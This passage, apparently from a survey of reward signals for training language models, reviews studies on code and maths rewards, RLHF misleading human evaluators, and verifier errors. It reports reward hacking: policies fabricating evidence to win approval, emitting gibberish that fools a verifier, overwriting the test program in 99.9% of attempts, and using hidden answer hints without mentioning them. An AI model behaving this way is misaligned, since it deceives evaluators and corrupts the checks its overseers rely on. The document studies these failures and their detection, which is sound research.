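One problem asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A program that multiplies all the cells together and divides by each cell's value passes 84% of the tests, then times out because the numbers become too large. Another program takes a sounder approach but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. The first program earns more partial credit, even though the second would be easier to fix.

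Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. On each problem, they made one small training update and measured whether it made a known correct program more likely. The updates had almost no overall effect, because some of the sampled programs made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 sorted the failed programs into those that needed small repairs and those that took a wrong or inefficient approach. In 57% of the 392 groups, partial credit encouraged at least one program with a bad approach while discouraging at least one that needed only a small repair.

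More detailed scores alone therefore don't explain *CodeScaler*'s success. Its scores must also have tracked correctness better than pass rates do. When its labels were loosened to count a program as good if it passed more than 70% of the tests, the resulting policy's average fell from 38.6% to 37.9%. But this policy did better on the two sets of contest problems and worse mainly on MBPP, so the evidence against counting partly correct programs as good is mixed.

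### Rewards that never run the program

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared a reward based on running tests with four that are easier to compute. Each of the four checked one property of the answer: whether it contained code in the right format, had valid syntax, passed a static checker (which doesn't run the code), or resembled a reference solution.

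They used GRPO to train four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the hard part of *ACECODER*'s dataset. Two write text from left to right, as most language models do. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several rounds. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on HumanEval, MBPP, extended versions of both, and LiveCodeBench.

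| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity to reference | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Tests | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Tests gave the best result on Qwen2.5-Coder, and static checking did on the other three models. Its lead on Seed-Coder is far too small to matter, since solving one more of HumanEval's 164 problems raises the score by 0.6 points. The two diffusion models are better evidence, because static checking leads by 2 to 3 points on them.

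Training on test results barely improved most of these models and lowered DiffuCoder's average. Ouyang and colleagues chose hard problems because programs rarely pass every test there, which gives rewards that are easier to compute the best chance to help. The comparison therefore shows that tests can be a weak training signal when a policy seldom succeeds, but not that static checking measures correctness better. The rewards might rank differently on easier problems.

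Compared with checking only format or syntax, running the tests roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, while static checking added little.

### Combining both rewards for software agents

Much recent work trains agents to fix problems in real software projects by reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that reads the full record of an attempt and estimates the probability that the attempt solved the problem. The model learned from single attempts labelled by tests, not from pairs of attempts.

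The researchers trained agents from the same starting model with tests, with the reward model and with both. In the combined version, s is the reward model's score, between 0 and 1:

- **Problem solved:** 1 + s
- **Problem not solved:** s
- **Attempt unfinished:** s − 0.5

A successful attempt always receives at least as much reward as a failed one, and the reward model ranks attempts with the same result. In mathematics, Pronesti and colleagues likewise put correctness first in their ranking.

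| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Reward model | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Tests and the reward model performed almost equally well, and combining them worked best on all four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, the policy trained with both solved 54.8%, and the one trained with tests alone solved 51.8%. Using only the reward model led to faster progress early on but weaker results later, probably because some of its scores were wrong. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks (2026)*, a survey, recommends basing the reward on test results wherever they are available.

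The last row of the table shows that selection tests can mislead. In an early trial, Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved best-of-n selection by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points). Training was steady with one but collapsed with the other. The reward model used in the collapsed run was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores poorly predicted the actual chance of success. Best-of-n depends only on the top-scoring attempt, whereas training uses the scores of all attempts.

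The smallest reward model in *CodeScaler*, with 1.7 billion parameters, was worse than Skywork at picking the best of eight programs, scoring 38.2% against 41.2%. But it trained a better policy, which scored 35.4% against 32.0% for Skywork's when both had the same protection against broken code.

### Training models to compare programs

A language model can also judge programs by reasoning about them before giving a verdict. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studied how to train such judges. Each judge saw a problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test, and earned a reward for picking it. Random guessing would be right 32% of the time.

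The judges trained on 50,000 easy lists, in which the wrong programs passed fewer than half the tests. The researchers then tested them on programs from stronger models, on wrong programs that passed 70–90% of the tests, and on programs altered to mislead a judge. Earlier code judges, most of which give a score without reasoning, are easily misled by changes that don't affect a program's behaviour.

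Full reinforcement learning usually produced the best judge, but the part of the method that helped most depended on the judge's size. Judges with 1.5 billion parameters benefited most from training on their own latest answers. At 14 billion, written reasoning helped most, especially when the wrong programs were nearly right. Learning from wrong verdicts as well as right ones helped at every size and kept large judges stable during training. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO on fixed data came close to the full method with less than a fifth of the compute.

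Venkatkrishna and colleagues scored the judges' choices instead of training policies on them, partly because a policy's improvement is a poor measure of how good its reward is. Some models improve even when their rewards are random, since training can bring out abilities they already have. This may partly explain why a reward as crude as static checking sometimes worked about as well as tests.

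## Human approval and correctness

The experiments on mathematics and code scored policies against answer keys or unit tests. Without either, a developer usually has to ask people whether the outputs are right, and training may raise their approval without making the policy more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately. After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the number of wrong outputs stayed about the same. A later critique traced much of the result on one of the two tasks to flaws in the training set-up, though it did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

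### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, which has questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The answer key comes from people who had no time limit. The programming task used APPS, which has difficult problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

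Wen and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. After teaching them to imitate good answers, they trained them with PPO on three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward model (reading).** It learned from 8,525 human ratings of single arguments.
- **General reward model (reading).** It learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers.
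- **Simple tests (programming).** A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The simple tests served as a proxy for human judgment because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward from these tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Only the general reward model learned from comparisons, so the other two results concern other kinds of flawed reward.

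Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For 250 questions per task, both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which policy had produced each, and they earned more for correct verdicts. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was right.

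### Four measures

Wen and colleagues report four measures:

- **Correctness:** the share of outputs that are right.
- **Human approval:** the share that evaluators accept as right.
- **Evaluation error rate:** the share that evaluators misjudge, in either direction.
- **False positive rate:** the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept. To keep the comparison fair, this covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

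Invented counts for 100 answers show how approval can rise while correctness stays flat:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 30 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, approved | 20 | 32 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 18 |
| **Correctness** | 50% | 50% |
| **Approval** | 50% | 62% |
| **Error rate** | 40% | 52% |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 64% |

The only change is that evaluators now accept 12 more wrong answers. A developer who measured only approval would see a 12-point improvement.

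### What happened after training

The real results followed this pattern. Correctness barely changed with any of the three rewards, while the other measures all rose:

| Reward | Approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

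These figures also show roughly where the extra approval went. If correctness stayed exactly flat, then

change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

With the general reward model, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points of added approval. In programming, wrong answers account for all of the added approval. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while their approvals of right answers fell by 4.8 points. Their error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, partly because "unsure" counted as a rejection even when the answer was right.

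The false positive rates come from only about 100 questions per setting, but increases of 18 to 24 points are large even for a sample of that size. Most evaluators made more errors after the policy's training (71%, 76% and 90% for the three rewards, in the order of the table), so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increases. Evaluators didn't try less hard either. Readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540).

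### How wrong outputs became harder to catch

On the reading task, the starting model already made up evidence, but the evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In some arguments, the model switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had subtler logical errors. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported its answer with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

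The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the policy had never encountered them, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained policy also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading the code. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

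Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had detected bad behaviour almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained policy.

### Policies trained on the correct answers

In a further test, Wen and colleagues based the reward on the answer key or the full set of unit tests. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, so measuring only approval would have hidden the improvement. The false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards.

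In the study's closest thing to a comparison between ground-truth-trained and preference-trained policies, the ground-truth-trained policy did better on both correctness and false positives. On the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

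Training a model only for correctness can make its outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only right answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately as training went on. The reward did not favour clear writing, whereas the flawed rewards studied by Wen and colleagues favoured outputs that looked right.

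Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded solutions for being right and for convincing a much smaller model, which had learned from comparisons of right and wrong solutions. In a second role, the policy was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the small model, and these helped train the small model's next version. After several rounds, contractors could judge the solutions the policy wrote in its first role as well as they had judged the starting model's. The policy was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone.

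The researchers also rewarded a policy only for convincing the small model. When that model was a thousandth of the policy's size, this reward could push accuracy below 20% until the fourth round of retraining. A model ten times larger resisted such attacks after the first round.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 follow-up, tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by training a separate model to rewrite finished solutions so they are easier to check. It reports no such loss but leaves tests with human evaluators to future work.

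### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind Wen and colleagues' study and found that, on the reading task, neither reward model received the passage during training. The models could score arguments on how plausible they sounded, but not on whether the passage supported them.

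The policy also received only a short opening excerpt from each passage. According to GPT-4o, about 86–88% of these excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the resulting policies each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and improved the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the passages. Even without them, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the model or the prompts.

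Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were part of the design, because real evaluators with little time have incomplete information too. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention the limits and presents its training as standard RLHF.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate. It also shows that a reward model trained on general preferences can teach correctness when it has the relevant information. However, Wen and colleagues found that correctness rose when the reward came from the answer key, which suggests that the shortened passages were not the whole problem. If that run used the same short passages, the policy could still learn something from them or from clues in the answer choices, and the text missing from the reward model's input hurt correctness more than the text missing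 from the policy's.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so their work does not show whether the more accurate policy's remaining errors were also more persuasive. If evaluators accepted 70% of those errors, as in the original experiment, they would approve about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. Before training, with 51 wrong answers and a 47% false positive rate, they would approve about 24. Evaluators could therefore miss a larger share of the errors but approve fewer wrong answers overall.

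The programming result is less clearly affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment without these limits.

### Newer models and assisted raters

Later studies test parts of Wen and colleagues' design with newer models, expert raters or AI assistance. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models for changing the beliefs of listeners, who appear to have been simulated. After 100 training steps, the average number of fabricated claims per conversation had risen from about one to more than six. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased misleading language. Neither result includes a false positive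 rate for human evaluators, so they don't show how often newer models would fool people.

AI assistance could help raters catch errors, but it can also persuade them to accept the assistant's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items with known answers. Some raters received three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, in random order. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts and filled in many of the answers.

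| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks with Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because assisted raters did better on the items the model got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may have contributed. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On items where the AI had low confidence, assistance raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted the AI's correct suggestions and only rarely because they overrode its errors.

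Agreement with an answer can also make people less careful. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), users who agreed with a model's output tended to trust it even when its reasoning was flawed, and missing steps were the hardest errors to spot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which an AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

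Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognized an error, they often left their own rating unchanged. The planted errors did not come from a policy trained to win approval, and such a policy might produce errors that are harder to catch.

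Longer review should help on QuALITY, since the people who wrote its answer key had no time limit, but Wen and colleagues did not measure how the false positive rate changes with more time. Hearing opposing arguments may also help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Accuracy rose less on related topics, and that rise was not statistically significant.

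In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

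Giving the raters the search results and evidence, without the checker's conclusions, raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%. Showing them the checker's explanations, verdicts and confidence made them rely on it too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer began to reduce their accuracy.

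## Errors in the checks that stand for ground truth

Scoring answers with a verifier avoids the limits of human judgment, but verifiers sometimes reject right answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). Many comparisons of preference training with ground-truth training use similar checks to train the ground-truth policy and to score both policies. Errors in these checks can weaken the ground-truth policy, distort the final scores, or both.

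### How often verifiers are wrong

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three common checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, taking GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. On answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and as few as 78% on one dataset. A checker may, for example, reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". The checkers rejected right answers more often when they came from stronger models, partly because only those models could solve some of the problems with complicated answers.

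A checker's accuracy depends heavily on the form of the answer. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the rule-based checker Math-Verify correctly judged 83.6% of numerical answers, 72.0% of algebraic expressions, 19.4% of multiple-choice answers and 8.6% of text answers. Half of the answers were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The multiple-choice and text scores are far below that, probably because answers Math-Verify could not parse counted as errors.

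The best language-model judge was right 95.8% of the time on the same set. On a harder set, built from answers on which strong judges had disagreed, the best score was about 72%. Since 71% of those answers were wrong, rejecting all of them would have done almost as well.

Aggarwal and colleagues audited cases where Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI model they used as a judge, on problems whose correct answers were equations, matrices and similar objects. They sampled 100 answers that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the two agreed. o3 was right in 94.05% of these cases and Math-Verify in the rest. In one typical failure, Math-Verify rejected −4in because the reference was −4ni.

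These percentages cover only answers on which the two disagreed, so they aren't overall accuracies. The published figures also imply that 88 of the 93 answers that only Math-Verify accepted were wrong. Rule-based checks can therefore produce false positives on complicated answers, although the audit doesn't show how often.

A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, acceptance rates for the same set of rewritten correct answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four configurations of widely used checkers.

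Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs. In another study in the review, an automated attack found at least one wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems. Answer keys also contain errors. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, the programming benchmark, are wrong.

### How a faulty check changes the gap

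Suppose a verifier accepts a share T of a policy's right answers and a share F of its wrong ones. If the policy's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

T·a + F·(1 − a)

Suppose the verifier accepts right answers at rate T and wrong answers at rate F. If these rates are the same for both policies, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by T − F. The verifier's errors then shrink the measured gap but can't reverse it unless F is greater than T.

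However, T and F may differ between policies. A policy trained on a checker can learn to format answers the way the checker accepts, while a preference-trained policy may format them the way people like. A stronger policy may also solve more of the problems whose answers the checker handles badly. The table shows what happens when the ground-truth-trained policy is right 70% of the time, the preference-trained policy 60%, and the checker accepts no wrong answers.

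| Right answers accepted, ground-truth-trained | Right answers accepted, preference-trained | Measured accuracies | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70.0 and 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 86% | 86% | 60.2 and 51.6 | 8.6 |
| 95% | 80% | 66.5 and 48.0 | 18.5 |
| 80% | 95% | 56.0 and 57.0 | −1.0 |

In results from Huang and colleagues, changing the grader reversed the order of two policies on one benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and, separately, with a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecked every answer that the rules rejected. When rules also graded the final tests, the hybrid-trained policy led by 3.2 points over six benchmarks (58.3% to 55.1%). When GPT-4o graded them, its lead shrank to 2.0 points (60.4% to 58.4%). On Minerva Math, one of the six, it led by 3.7 points under the rules but trailed by 3.3 points under GPT-4o. Neither policy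 was preference-trained, but changing the grader could alter the measured gap between preference-trained and ground-truth-trained policies in the same way.

Verifier errors also affect what the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors scale the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by T − F, where T is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Learning should slow as T − F falls and stop when it reaches zero, and the policy should get worse when T − F is negative.

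Experiments mostly agree with the simple theory. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the theory does not predict. In an experiment on code, false positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same T − F.

### When the policy finds the mistakes

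Errors do much more damage when a policy can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues deliberately added flaws to a verifier for arithmetic problems. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause such harm, because using it earned too little extra reward.

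Policies also learn to exploit naturally occurring flaws in verifiers. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to verify answers, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. They then used it in the hybrid verifier to train a policy. After about 450 training steps the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy did not improve, and accuracy on the test problems soon collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

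Training the verifier made some attacks more effective. Wrong answers with a misleading opening, such as a claim that the answer was correct, fooled the model 21.7% of the time before training and 35.0% afterwards. Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and the main types of attack succeeded against them about 1% of the time or less.

This is overoptimization, even though the verifier had the correct answers and nobody had supplied preference comparisons. An exact check can cause a similar problem if it covers too little of the task. For example, if a squaring program is tested only on the inputs 2 and 3, a program that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3 will pass, whatever it does with other numbers. Helff and colleagues, also in the review, studied logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. Their checker tested only whether an answer labelled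 the given examples correctly, so the trained policies often listed the labels instead of finding a rule. From about step 250, the true score stalled while the checker's score kept rising.

The damage can be greater when a policy can alter the tests. In a study by Wu and Tang, the language model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode problems. Lowering the reward signal for attempts whose internal activity resembled a shortcut reduced the overwriting rate to 24.9% and raised the share of problems solved to 12.0%.

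Models do not always learn to cheat when they can. In another experiment of this kind, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests when they had not first trained on examples of doing so. Weak tests for MBPP, the set of simple programming problems, inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

### Guesses and hidden hints

A policy can also earn reward for a right answer it reached without solving the problem. On a question with m options, a random guess is right with probability 1/m. If two policies guess at random whenever they can't solve a question, the measured gap in their accuracy is (1 − 1/m) times the gap in the share of questions they solve. That is 80% of the gap with five options and 50% on true-or-false questions.

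Multiple-choice options also let a model work backwards from the listed answers. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 57.2%.

Training can make such shortcuts more common. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a model on 1,000 multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. Accuracy rose sharply on the training questions but not on the test questions. In a second experiment, they hid the right answer to each mathematics problem in its ID number. To test whether the policy used this hint, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still solved the problem. By about step 20, more than 90% of the responses they analysed depended on the hint, often with plausible working that never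 mentioned it.

### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy can also rise when the reward contains no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
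| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Correct rewards had a much clearer advantage on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random and wrong-answer rewards also almost never helped Llama and OLMo models.

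Rewarding format alone can sharply reduce accuracy. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct earned a reward whenever it put its answer to a grade-school problem in the required tags. Within 100 steps, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This was a single run on 100 training problems, but it shows that the 13.8-point gain on the larger model doesn't hold for every Qwen model.

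Random-reward gains make it hard to interpret comparisons run only on Qwen. Suppose a preference-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 25 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for the ground-truth-trained version. The ratio of gains would be 25 / 29.1, or 0.86, which looks like a small loss. Subtracting the 21.4-point random-reward gain from both would lower the ratio to (25 − 21.4) / (29.1 − 21.4), or 0.47. The two policies would differ by 4.1 points either way, but most of each gain would have happened without any useful reward.

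In Pronesti and colleagues' experiment, process rewards and a verifier nearly tied on this same model, so a random-reward run would help show how much the model learned from either. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review use a Qwen model.

### Why random rewards can work

Under random rewards, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so training should have no consistent direction. Shao and colleagues found that much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points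 without any training.

The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this shift to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change each token's probability. The limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so even random rewards can strengthen behaviors that are already common. With clipping turned off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

Another explanation is that the model had memorized the test. According to research that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that strong models improve because they write fewer wrong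 answers for random rewards to reinforce.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on OLMo-2, using newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. They took one checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and another from shortly after training on more specialized data began. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards, 16 times.

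| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that earned rewards can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint already had abilities it did not reliably use, and that random updates sometimes brought them out. The gains varied widely between runs, and the best results were far above the averages.

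Two checkpoints with the same starting accuracy can also respond very differently to training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

These findings led Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) to choose a Llama model for their MATH tests in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, because improvements in a Qwen model might not have come from the methods they were comparing.

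### What a study needs to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that studies of verifier-based training should report. For a gap between preference training and ground-truth training, the most important are these:

- **The verifier and the final grader.** Both need a name, a version and their exact settings. The final grader should be separate from the training verifier.
- **Error rates for each policy.** People or a stronger judge should check answers from both policies, at the start and end of training. If m is a policy's measured accuracy, its true accuracy is (m − F) / (T − F).
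- **The true score throughout training.** Huang and colleagues' tables list the best result from each run, and the policy that later collapsed scores 58.1% there, almost level with the best policy. Reporting the final result as well would reveal the collapse.
- **Control runs.** Random and format-only rewards show how much the model improves without learning which answers are right. The starting model also needs a good prompt, since Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers overstated the benefit of reinforcement learning by underestimating the starting model.
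- **More than one model family, and new problems.** A result that appears only on Qwen, or only on problems older than the model, may depend on what that model had already learned.
- **Several runs.** The spread between runs shows whether a gap of a few points could be chance.

A small audit of the grader is not enough to establish a small gap between two policies. Suppose a grader marks 60.2% of a policy's answers correct and never accepts a wrong one, and people find that it accepts 86% of a sample of 200 right answers. The margin of error on the 86% is about 5 points either way, so the policy's true accuracy could be from about 66% to 74%. To establish a gap of 2 or 3 points, researchers would need a much larger sample, or people would have to regrade every test answer from both policies.

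## What the gaps suggest for tasks without a ground truth

Planning a trip or proposing a research project has no answer key, so nobody can measure the gap there. Applying the results from games, mathematics and programming to such tasks takes an argument with several premises:

- On checkable tasks, preference-trained policies often do somewhat worse than ground-truth-trained ones.
- Raters make similar mistakes on uncheckable tasks.
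- Reward models trained on their choices fail in similar ways.
- Training pushes the policy about as hard against those reward models.
- Preference training therefore costs about as much on uncheckable tasks.

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would be vague because the gap varied so much across checkable tasks. In the Atari game Seaquest, preference-trained policies fell short by almost the whole score, while in some programming experiments learned rewards had a small lead.

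The conclusion also means different things for different tasks. A research project will succeed or fail, but raters can't tell in advance which, so a gap exists that nobody sees. The family's reaction is most of what matters for a birthday poem, so there may be little ground truth for a preference-trained policy to miss.

### Raters' mistakes

The experiments provide less evidence about human raters than their number suggests. Most of those with language models used an answer key, a set of tests or another model to determine which output was better. Those comparisons may contain few of the mistakes that people make when they judge an essay or a plan.

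One bias that could carry over to tasks without a ground truth is a dislike of caution. Zhao and colleagues found that the vast majority of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's backtracking on mathematics and logic problems served no purpose in the answer where it occurred. They also disturbed models' written reasoning in three ways. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model lost a lot of accuracy each time. A version trained on R1's reasoning lost much less, and randomly inserting the word "not" hardly affected it. The experiment doesn't isolate backtracking as the cause, but the result is consistent with their argument that backtracking helps overall.

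A rater comparing two research reports could likewise mark down the one that rechecks its sources. In mathematics, developers would eventually notice the harm from that preference because accuracy would fall. Developers can tell raters to reward rechecking, but only if they already know it helps.

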